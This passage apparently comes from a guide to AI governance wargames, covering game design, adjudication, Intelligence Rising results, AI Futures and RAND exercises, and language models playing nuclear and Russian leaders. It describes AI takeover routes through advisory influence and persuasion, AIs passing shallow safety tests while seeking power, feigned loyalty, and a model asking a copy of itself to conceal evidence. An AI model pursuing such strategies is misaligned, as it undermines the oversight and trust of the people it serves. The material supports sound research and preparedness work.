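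### Pace and information

A designer can fix the pace of AI progress in advance, let it depend on the players' investments, or leave it to the facilitator. In Intelligence Rising, the pace depends on investment, but the game's creators set it faster overall than their own median forecasts, partly because they doubted anyone could realistically act out the politics of 2050. They told players about this bias in every debrief. To their chagrin, real progress later came closer to the accelerated pace than they had expected.

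The pace that designers choose for a game can produce results that look like findings. In most games of Intelligence Rising, governments fell behind and reacted to problems that AI products had already caused. But the designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. The players' failure to do so is informative, but how quickly they fell behind as a result reflects the designers' assumption. Designers could test how much this assumption matters by running the same game at half the pace.

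In the board exercise, the clock might cover three days instead of ten years. Deciding what the directors know is more delicate. If they have read the whole six-step chain, they will know the model has an unwanted goal and will probably shut it down. Real directors would have a memo from one worried engineer, a reassuring reply from the managers and a model whose work has been excellent. The facilitator can withhold the truth until the debrief, as Avin and colleagues did with any hidden facts in their games.

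Secrets between teams put a different kind of pressure on players. *AGI development role-playing game*, a player's account of a variant of Intelligence Rising, describes groups with secret goals, resources and weaknesses. In each round, the groups negotiate for 20 minutes, during which each may send the organisers one private action. They then spend ten minutes announcing up to two public actions.

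Too much information is also a problem. When AI progress opened up many research options at once, some of Avin and colleagues' players chose at random or took the first one that seemed good enough. The designers thought this might reflect a real difficulty, but a designer who sees it in a trial run should first try offering fewer options.

### Adjudication

Someone has to decide whether the board's order to restore the old model works. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) sets out the main methods of adjudication, drawing on the US Naval War College's handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the adjudicator uses professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the outcome. Any of these can be closed, with the adjudicators deciding among themselves, or open, with the players taking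 part.

Prussian wargame umpires in the 1820s decided outcomes with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow. Rules limit the umpire's bias, but they don't cover moves that nobody anticipated, such as a director telephoning the health minister. Judgement can handle such moves, but it gives the umpire great power over the story. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls umpires the dominant players and wants analysts to study their behaviour along with everyone else's.

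Epstein also measured how much the method matters, using 378 player actions from nine games that his own organisation had run with an AI referee. The games concerned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Each player stated the chance that an action would succeed, and the rules turned that chance into a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated chance in %) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

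A stated chance of 60% gives a target of 9, because a roll of 9 or more comes up 60% of the time. The rules then added a bonus of up to 3 to the roll if the action had more arguments for it than against it, or subtracted a penalty if it had fewer. With a bonus of 2, a roll of 7 is enough, so the chance rises to 70%.

Epstein kept every die roll the same and had AI judges rule on the actions again. Running the same judge a second time changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the judge could only adjust the target set by the rules, and 14 to 16% when it set the target itself. Counting successes would not have revealed such changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the outcomes that the rules had produced, but the total rose only from 271 successes to 279.

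The reversals mattered most for conclusions that rested on few rulings. One published finding, that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings across the nine games, and its frequency changed every time Epstein reran a judge. Another finding depended on 190 rulings, and its frequency changed in only one repeat run, by a single game. The players' moves were scripted and all the judges were AIs, so the percentages may not apply to human umpires. Epstein also did not measure which rulings were right. Designers can still count how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

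The ending of the board exercise may depend only on whether the restoration works and whether the model's own monitoring hides a failure. The designer could write rules for these two outcomes beforehand and leave the rest to the facilitator. Alternatively, a panel could use a method that Epstein takes from the wargame designer Mouat. Each member independently estimates the chance of success, all reveal their estimates at once, and a group of under about twenty uses the median. The spread of estimates is worth recording as a sign of disagreement, although in Epstein's AI panel it did not indicate which outcomes were likely to change.

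Players who feel outcomes are arbitrary may start playing to please the umpire. Epstein mentions a rule of thumb among practitioners that people accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, though he could not trace it to a published source.

### Keeping a record

Bartels advises designers to decide what information they want and build the game to elicit it. That information is almost always a decision, the process that led to it, or the players' reaction to the result. For the board, the process is probably the most useful. A record that the board voted 5–4 to wait is of little use unless someone also wrote down that two directors were waiting for a lawyer's opinion.

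A group's decision can also hide what its members think. In games about military escalation, Bartels has often found that the group's choice differed from the average of its members' individual choices. It takes two minutes to have each director write down a private vote before the discussion, and the votes show whether the meeting changed anyone's mind.

The record should also include the adjudicator's important rulings, with the reason for each and the assumptions behind it. Avin and colleagues also used the debrief to record players' disagreements with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Keeping these records takes time, and tired organisers would rather skip it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had a form for logging each game's main events and themes, but completed it for only 17 of the 43 games in their study. A designer can avoid such gaps by appointing a note-taker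 who has no other job and scheduling the write-up for the next morning.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin conceived at the Cambridge research centre CSER, is mainly a teaching game. Its stated purposes are to make radically transformative AI feel plausible, pass on lessons from AI governance research, and study how decision-makers think about the subject. "Radically transformative" here means capable of changing society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

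A game normally has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. It runs for four to six rounds of about half an hour, each representing two years. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together.

Each team may take two policy actions a round. These can be anything the players think of, from a new law to a naval blockade, but the limit forces teams to prioritize. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, requires at least one action to be public. Each team also assigns all its AI researchers, which the game calls talent, to projects on a technology tree, and can keep this research secret. Basic research unlocks products, military and other capabilities, and further research.

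The facilitator tracks each team's soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. A team wins if it leads every other team by at least 3 points in one of these for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if a team develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero.

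Here is how one turn might go, with invented moves and numbers. It is the third round, global stability is down to 5, and China leads the United States in cyber power by 6 to 4. For simplicity, the governments have no researchers of their own.

| Team | What everyone sees | What only the facilitator and the team's partners see |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Orders companies to report large training runs; campaigns for the president's re-election | Nothing |
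| China | Proposes an international declaration on AI safety | Works with Tencent to steal Alphabet's research |
| Alphabet | Opens a safety institute; recruits researchers abroad | Puts its three units of talent on the next level of the tree, and none on safety |
| Tencent | Funds university scholarships; assigns its talent to a new product | Lends its cyber power to the theft |

The facilitator resolves actions with six-sided dice, on which a 5 or 6 is a success. Research gets one die for each unit of talent, so Alphabet rolls three. If one success is enough, Alphabet's chance of a breakthrough is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Alphabet rolls 2, 3 and 5 and makes the breakthrough. China and Tencent roll four dice for the theft, which has about an 80% chance of success, and they also succeed.

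The breakthrough and the theft happened in the same two years, so the facilitator now has to judge whether the hackers got the new research or only the old. A die roll can't settle this. If they got the new research, the race is level. The facilitator rules that they did, and gives China a seventh point of cyber power for the access it has gained.

The facilitator then announces the public actions: a safety institute, a reporting rule, a diplomatic proposal and some scholarships. Stability falls to 4 because nobody dealt with the automated propaganda that an earlier product made possible. The Alphabet team doesn't know it has lost its lead. China is now 3 points ahead in cyber power and will win if the United States can't narrow the gap next turn. The United States team spent half its attention on an election, and a good note-taker would have recorded its reasons.

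### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours of play in total. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the patterns that the facilitators remembered and agreed on.

The four teams usually formed two blocs. Players for China and the Chinese company often sat at one table and planned together, although nobody told them to. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation, and deceived it more often. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first.

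Theft of model weights or of the ideas behind them was among the most common events. Thefts were often secret, so a team could lead for most of the game and discover near the end that its rival had everything it had built. Often one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft especially tempting and could change who was ahead in the final turn.

Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, while putting most of their researchers on making AI more capable. As they neared transformative AI, they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered a delay to the team about to deploy such an AI. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players were worried about AI risk in real life.

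Good endings nearly always needed coordination between rivals, and early agreements had the best chance because the parties had years to build trust. Agreements to slow down or develop the AI jointly were rare. When the parties reached one, the facilitator could ask each of them in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Even when everyone complied, a die roll typically still decided whether the AI was safe.

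The rules strongly influenced some patterns. The facilitators found that China could nationalise its companies more easily than the United States could, but they had required American players to pass extra checks representing Congress and the courts. Teams also had an incentive to build up cyber power, since a large enough lead in it wins the game. The refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the rules alone, because the facilitator offered players the choice and everyone lost if an AI was unsafe. Still, players may take risks on the last turn that they would not take in reality, because losing the game has no real consequences.

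A capability benchmark could provide evidence about only one of these patterns, theft. It could show that a model is good at finding software flaws, which would make theft easier, but not that a government would order the theft or that the victim would neglect its defences. It would not show that companies and states form blocs, that firms' spending on safety doesn't match their statements, or that the parties to a treaty cheat. The refusal to delay matters most to anyone who relies on benchmarks as a safeguard, because a test result that shows danger doesn't protect anyone if the company releases the model anyway.

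## Playing the part of the AI

In the board exercise, the facilitator could decide what the company's model does, but then the directors would face a script instead of an opponent who adapts to them. Alternatively, a player could take the role of the model. People playing presidents can draw on what they know of real ones, but nobody has met a system more capable than any human, and no human can fully imitate one.

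### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project runs the best-known game in which someone plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described a June 2025 session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He recounts a dozen people sitting around a conference table, including players in the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and a man who played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months.

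The details vary between versions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the parts of the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each player should do what their actor realistically would, given what it knows and wants. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The notice allows three to four hours, but some sessions have taken more than six.

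In Adler's session, the AI's abilities rose at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A fixed schedule saves time and lets everyone concentrate on politics, but the players cannot discover that the technology advances more slowly than the designers expected.

A dice roll determined the AI's values. Adler's character was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that wants what people want, or one with a mixture of good and bad goals. If the facilitator keeps the result secret, the other players have to judge the AI by its behavior, as a real company would.

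The ending can depend heavily on that roll. Zvi played the head of OpenAI in a November 2024 game, which he describes in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. The game ended well, but he thought this was only because the AI had rolled almost ideal values. The players had agreed to a pause by the end, but it was too loose to have stopped a hostile AI. If a designer's table makes the AI friendly on a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die, about a third of games will start with a friendly AI. If a third of all games then end well, the client may have learned only the odds the designer chose.

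A friendly or obedient AI does not guarantee a good ending either. According to the description of *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*, Win-Win's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, many of these games end with one person taking over the world.

### The limits of a human player

Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. A person can play the AI in the first round, when it is roughly as capable as a skilled employee, but by the last round it is supposed to be far more capable than anyone at the table. The AI's play is therefore least realistic in the later rounds, which decide the outcome.

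A facilitator can partly make up for the player's limits by ruling that the AI's plans work better than the player's description would justify. If the player says, "I persuade the defence secretary," the facilitator can declare the secretary persuaded. But the outcome then depends on the facilitator's beliefs about what a superintelligence could do. Zvi found that assumptions about when abilities such as superhuman persuasion arrive had a big effect on his game. Another player tried both an AI Futures game and a similar 90-minute one, and learned about as much from the short one. In both, that player wished creative strategies didn't depend on quick calls by a busy game master.

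A human player is also likely to be impatient. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give people a strong bias towards action that real life does not. They were writing about military games, but the point applies especially to playing an AI, because a real system might do its job well for two years while it waits, whereas a player who has only an afternoon will probably try something early in the session.

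So a win for the AI player is more informative than a loss. If a person wins using moves that a clever human could think of, and the rulings were fair, a more capable system could probably find those moves too. If the person loses, a better player might still have won. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar argument about passed and failed tests. The difficulty is smaller when the system is not superhuman. The METR researcher who played an AI agent inside Anthropic was imitating agents weaker than experts at strategy, and so could hold back where necessary.

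In the board exercise, designers could have two or three people play the model together and give them the directors' likely questions the day before, to imitate a system that thinks much faster than the board. The note-taker should also mark each success that came from a ruling about the AI's superior ability. If the model keeps its position only because the facilitator twice ruled that a director believed it, the report should include that.

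### Two games with opposite endings

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who objected to TakeOverBench's 8-hour scale, has compared two variants of the AI Futures exercise. In "Plan A", the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than he expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

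Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could threaten. When the United States proposes a pause, China knows that if it refuses, the Americans will carry on and probably win the race, so it is better off accepting almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has fewer chips and less influence, so when it proposes the pause, it has little to offer a leading country that doesn't care about the risk of takeover. In the game, China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

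Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, and he would like to see someone try again. The scenario also leaves China very little time, because it begins only about nine months before superintelligence. Each variant was played only once, with a new roll for the AI's goals, which isn't enough to establish that a Chinese-led pause would fail. But the argument about leverage doesn't depend on the dice rolls, and a specialist in Chinese foreign policy could examine it without playing the game.

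The second game also produced a consequence that a written plan might well have missed. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important because it makes most of the advanced chips. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, destroying 70 units raises one month of Taiwan's output from 3% of the world's stock to 10%. Kwa notes that this could also happen without missiles, if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and made the existing stock obsolete.

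### Influence through advice

The AIs in Kwa's game gained power largely by talking to people. He concluded that an AI could in effect take over this way early in the game, when it was very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser because their rivals have one. The AIs could then use any conflict between people to advance their own goals. For instance, a company's chief executive and a minister who distrust each other may both ask an AI what the other is planning, and they are unlikely to compare the answers.

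Zvi, who represented the company, similarly concluded that leaders would hand decisions to the AIs without being manipulated, as long as the AIs appeared helpful and aligned, because anyone who refused would lose to someone who didn't. His company tried to raise its worries about alignment with the president, but the president's player was busy with geopolitics and never responded.

Persuasion can also make an obedient AI dangerous. Developers write a specification that sets out how a model should behave. A model might have bad goals but still follow its specification and accept correction. If the people it advises gradually come to share its values, they may rewrite the specification to match, and the model can then pursue its goals while following its instructions. The managers in the six-step chain do much the same thing.

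Safety tests didn't help in Kwa's second game. The AI sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so it passed. The players and facilitator decided what the tests covered, so the result isn't evidence about any real company's tests. But Kwa, who works on evaluations, knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, which are hard to test in a realistic setting. A test of persuasion over months would need officials who rely on the model's advice and have something to lose by taking it.

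All of this depends on how persuasive AIs turn out to be, and Kwa is not sure they will be as persuasive in real life as in the games. He still thinks it may be wise for developers to train models, as a precaution, to avoid undue influence over their users.

Others disagree strongly about the upper limit of persuasion. At the conference where he played, Zvi met people who believed that humans are already close to it, which he found absurd. He argued that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add unlimited time to think and practice on simulated listeners. A reader of his report quoted an older exchange in which the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anything could create a cult more effectively than the best cult leaders in history. Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks an ability stops at the most extreme case observed so far.

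Neither side has direct evidence about superhuman persuasion, but the games suggest that it may not be the deciding factor. In Kwa's account the AIs succeeded before they were superhuman, and in Zvi's they hardly needed to persuade anyone. It mattered more that people in power relied on the AIs' advice and had no independent way to check it. A company can investigate that dependence today by asking its directors how often they rejected a model's recommendation in the past year, and what they used to judge it.

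### How many AIs to model

A game needs a manageable number of characters, so its designer has to decide how many separate AIs exist. One reader of Kwa's account expected thousands or millions. In this reader's view, many of an AI's goals come from the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, and training mostly limits how the AI pursues them. Copies of the same model with different instructions would then be different agents, all equally intelligent and often working against each other.

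One of the organisers answered that the game had contained roughly that many AIs, but they were very unequal. All the copies in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of the world's AI population at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or warn people but had little power.

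Kokotajlo made a similar calculation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

The two sides can agree on the number of copies and still disagree about whether those copies would cooperate. Shared instructions make cooperation more likely, and an OpenAI incident in which a model asked another copy of itself to conceal evidence shows that copies sometimes do cooperate. But copies with the same instructions may compete if, for example, they are negotiating for different customers. In the game, AIs with different instructions often conflicted. During a power struggle at an American company, physical control of the computers and the ability to write the system prompt became important.

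How concentrated power is among AIs also depends on the game's assumptions. For part of Kwa's game, the company kept its best model to itself, and one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. Later the public had access to the best models too. The public's AIs did not change the outcome, though they might have if governments had paused development. A designer who represents all the AIs with one player rules out that possibility before the game begins. The board exercise would need only a second player to represent the copies that work in hospitals, whose instructions put patients first.

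### Language models as players

One reader of Zvi's account thought not having AIs play the AIs was a missed opportunity. Language models had already played other parts. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a simulated race in which Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each play the company that made it. The most detailed study of models as players is about nuclear war.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose what it would actually do, which could differ from what it had announced.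 Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. Threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

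| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of its games | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. The accidents were deliberate: the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and only the side affected knew that the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the program changed both to all-out war.

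GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, using nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, and it lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that its training to be helpful and harmless made it less willing to escalate but did not rule escalation out, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He concludes that safety evaluations should test models under different time pressures. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have caused some of the change.

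### The model, its reading or the rules

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider Payne's work thoughtful but object to calling such a game a wargame in the usual sense. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie runs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that wargames exist to show how people make judgements under pressure, including how they argue with colleagues and what they don't consider, while games between language models provide data about those models.

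Panda and Reddie also suggest that the escalation may have come from the models' training data, which would have contained far more reasons to escalate than to stop. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely appear in anything a model could read. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie have not tested it, and they acknowledge how uncertain such reasoning about models is.

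League and Dawson published a reply in September 2026, based on a small experiment they ran. Two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute faced a crisis, and AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways to back down, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

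This suggests that the rules and goals of a game may cause the escalation. Payne's rules gave players who wanted to win a good reason to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne anticipated a related objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He answered that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently from one another when given identical profiles. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but the game's rules could still be one reason all three models used nuclear weapons in most of their games.

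League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because their players had no assigned goal in the first two versions and never chose from a list. They propose to separate the two by using one version of one model in one scenario:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Players describe their moves freely | The original set-up, which found little escalation | The third version, in which players used nuclear weapons |
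| Players choose from a list | Not yet tried | Closest to Payne's set-up |

They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. If models escalate mainly in the right-hand column, the goal is the cause, and if they escalate mainly in the bottom row, the list is the cause. If they escalate about equally in all four cells, the cause is more likely to be the model or the scenario.

Running the same game many more times would not correct for a model's biases. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings give a very precise answer that is still too high. Human players' biases partly cancel out because they vary from person to person, but every copy of a model has the same ones. A researcher can detect them only by comparing the model with something else, such as another company's model, a group of people or a mathematically optimal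 strategy.

### A language model as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced an off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0 in the role of Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under military escort, and over five turns, NATO had to decide how to respond.

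The institute gave the model a set of weights for Russia's priorities and institutions, and a penalty for actions that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. The model kept up pressure without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic oil exports and staged video footage that showed Norway as the aggressor. In response, some players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

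The attachés and four experts on Russia assessed how realistic this was. They recognised Russian methods in the model's use of ambiguity and deniable action, but found it too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, acted out of wounded pride or took risks on the assumption that the other side would give way first. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty, which favoured caution, and partly to the model's tendency to produce reasonable, consensus-style text. The instructions also described Russia's institutions but not how its leader behaves.

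The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety treaty that does not provide for one, and the Latvian attaché noticed the error. Its explanations mostly described what a move achieved rather than why it had chosen that move over another, so nobody could tell what its goal was. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent purpose.

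Wolfe recommends giving the model a clear objective at the start and making it record the alternatives it rejected. This would help the people running the game tell a plan from a series of plausible moves. But a written objective may also change the play, as it seems to have done in League and Dawson's third version.

In all three projects, players tended to do what the game rewarded. The models escalated under Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, while the model in the institute's game, which penalized it, stayed below the threshold of war. League and Dawson's players backed down until the game gave one of them something to win. This is far from proof, because the models, scenarios and opponents were all different, but readers should check a game's scoring rules before drawing conclusions about the player.

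### What a move in a game is evidence of

A model's moves in a game are fairly good evidence of what it is able to do. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once it reached the middle of the escalation scale, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. So at least one model of that generation could build trust and then exploit it without being told to. This matters for any company that decides how much freedom to give a model based on its record on minor tasks.

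The same moves are much weaker evidence of propensity. The models were playing heads of state in an obviously fictional crisis, and may have treated a nuclear strike simply as a move in a game. Models now often recognise when someone is testing them, and wargames are among the easiest tests to recognise.

The behaviour matters even if the model is playing a part, because real users also give models roles, goals and deadlines. If the wording of a goal can turn a cautious player into an aggressive one, a similar change might affect a model that runs part of a company. Researchers can test this hypothesis on ordinary work, which gives the model fewer cues that it is in a game.

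A model may also be repeating what it has read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that plays a rogue AI has many stories to draw on, including *AI 2027*. If it pretends to be loyal and waits, it may have reasoned that waiting is the best strategy, or it may be copying one of these stories. League and Dawson suggest starting with a historical case and gradually changing the details until the model stops repeating the original events. A designer could do the same with *AI 2027*, for example by changing the scenario so that waiting hurts the AI's chances and seeing whether the model still waits.

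Panda and Reddie's main objection is weaker when the character is an AI. A language model is a poor substitute for a president in a game meant to show how people decide, but the designer of a takeover game also wants to learn how an AI plays. Today's model would still be standing in for a more capable successor with different training. The current model's safety training might also make it play the villain half-heartedly, so a designer who saw it lose would not know whether it lacked the ability or held back.

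Panda and Reddie see more promise in models as assistants to a human red team. In the board exercise, a person could play the company's model and ask a real model to suggest responses to each of the directors' moves. The model would quickly offer options the person hadn't considered, and the person would decide which to use and provide the persistence. The note-taker could record which suggestions came from the model, and the designer could then repeat the exercise with another company's model to see which suggestions recurred.

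## Rehearsing a government's response to a rogue AI

In the standard form of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players act as American officials who must advise the president after an AI-related emergency has begun. Nobody plays the AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which some researchers define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. One scenario involves a rogue AI, meaning one that people have lost control of.

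RAND's researchers doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to know what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared.

### The two-hour format

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Players need no preparation. They represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate the person who runs it.

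The session has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers questions. The players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted, then recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks the players how their earlier decisions look in hindsight, and some groups also work backward to identify what might have prevented the crisis. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't mention stays as it is today, so players can't assume, for example, that the power grid has become more secure.

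Note-takers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should already have written. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs. The team kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with many kinds of people. But this leaves players little time to deal with the consequences of their decisions, and in this respect the sessions are more like the decision games described earlier than a full tabletop exercise.

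In October 2025 Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the total only as "hundreds". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, on one scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

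Adding up the games in the published reports would not give a reliable total, because some may be counted twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and so does RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, published in November 2026. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. For the November report, an internal AI tool combined the notes and people reviewed the result. Anyone relying on that report might ask RAND how the tool handled opinions that only one player held.

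### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario starts in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack on the United States that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. 26 people are dead in Los Angeles, and US intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The principals have to decide how to respond, whom to suspect and how to prevent another attack.

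A week later in the story, they meet again and learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. Their motives are unknown.

The four groups were very different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
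| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last run. In the third run, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. So when Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted something, those players include both former deputy secretaries and people early in their careers, which makes what they wanted less likely to reflect one profession's habits. But how a junior analyst plays the Secretary of State is weak evidence of what a real one would do, and the team mostly doesn't separate its findings by group. They also ran the exercise only four times and changed the scenario slightly between runs.

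### Why the culprit mattered so much

In every run, the players' recommendations depended on who they thought had launched the attack.

| Suspected culprit | What players thought the United States should do | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable member |
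| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | A partner whose help is urgent |

These responses conflict. The United States can't easily rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to open its networks for a joint hunt. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50% chance that China did it, a 30% chance that an AI did and a 20% chance that terrorists did. If she chooses the best response to the most likely culprit, she still has a 50% chance of being wrong. If an AI was responsible, she has also antagonised the government whose help she needs and given the agents more time to spread.

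Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These would gain some time, but they don't settle what to do about China.

Time was also a problem. Players worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. But doubt about the culprit was a reason to wait. Faster attribution would help with both problems, which is why players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in it.

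Officials who mistake a model's attack for China's might prepare for war with the country they need as an ally. A hacking benchmark would not reveal this risk. The exercise adds evidence that people with relevant experience do get stuck on this problem, though an analyst could have identified it without an exercise.

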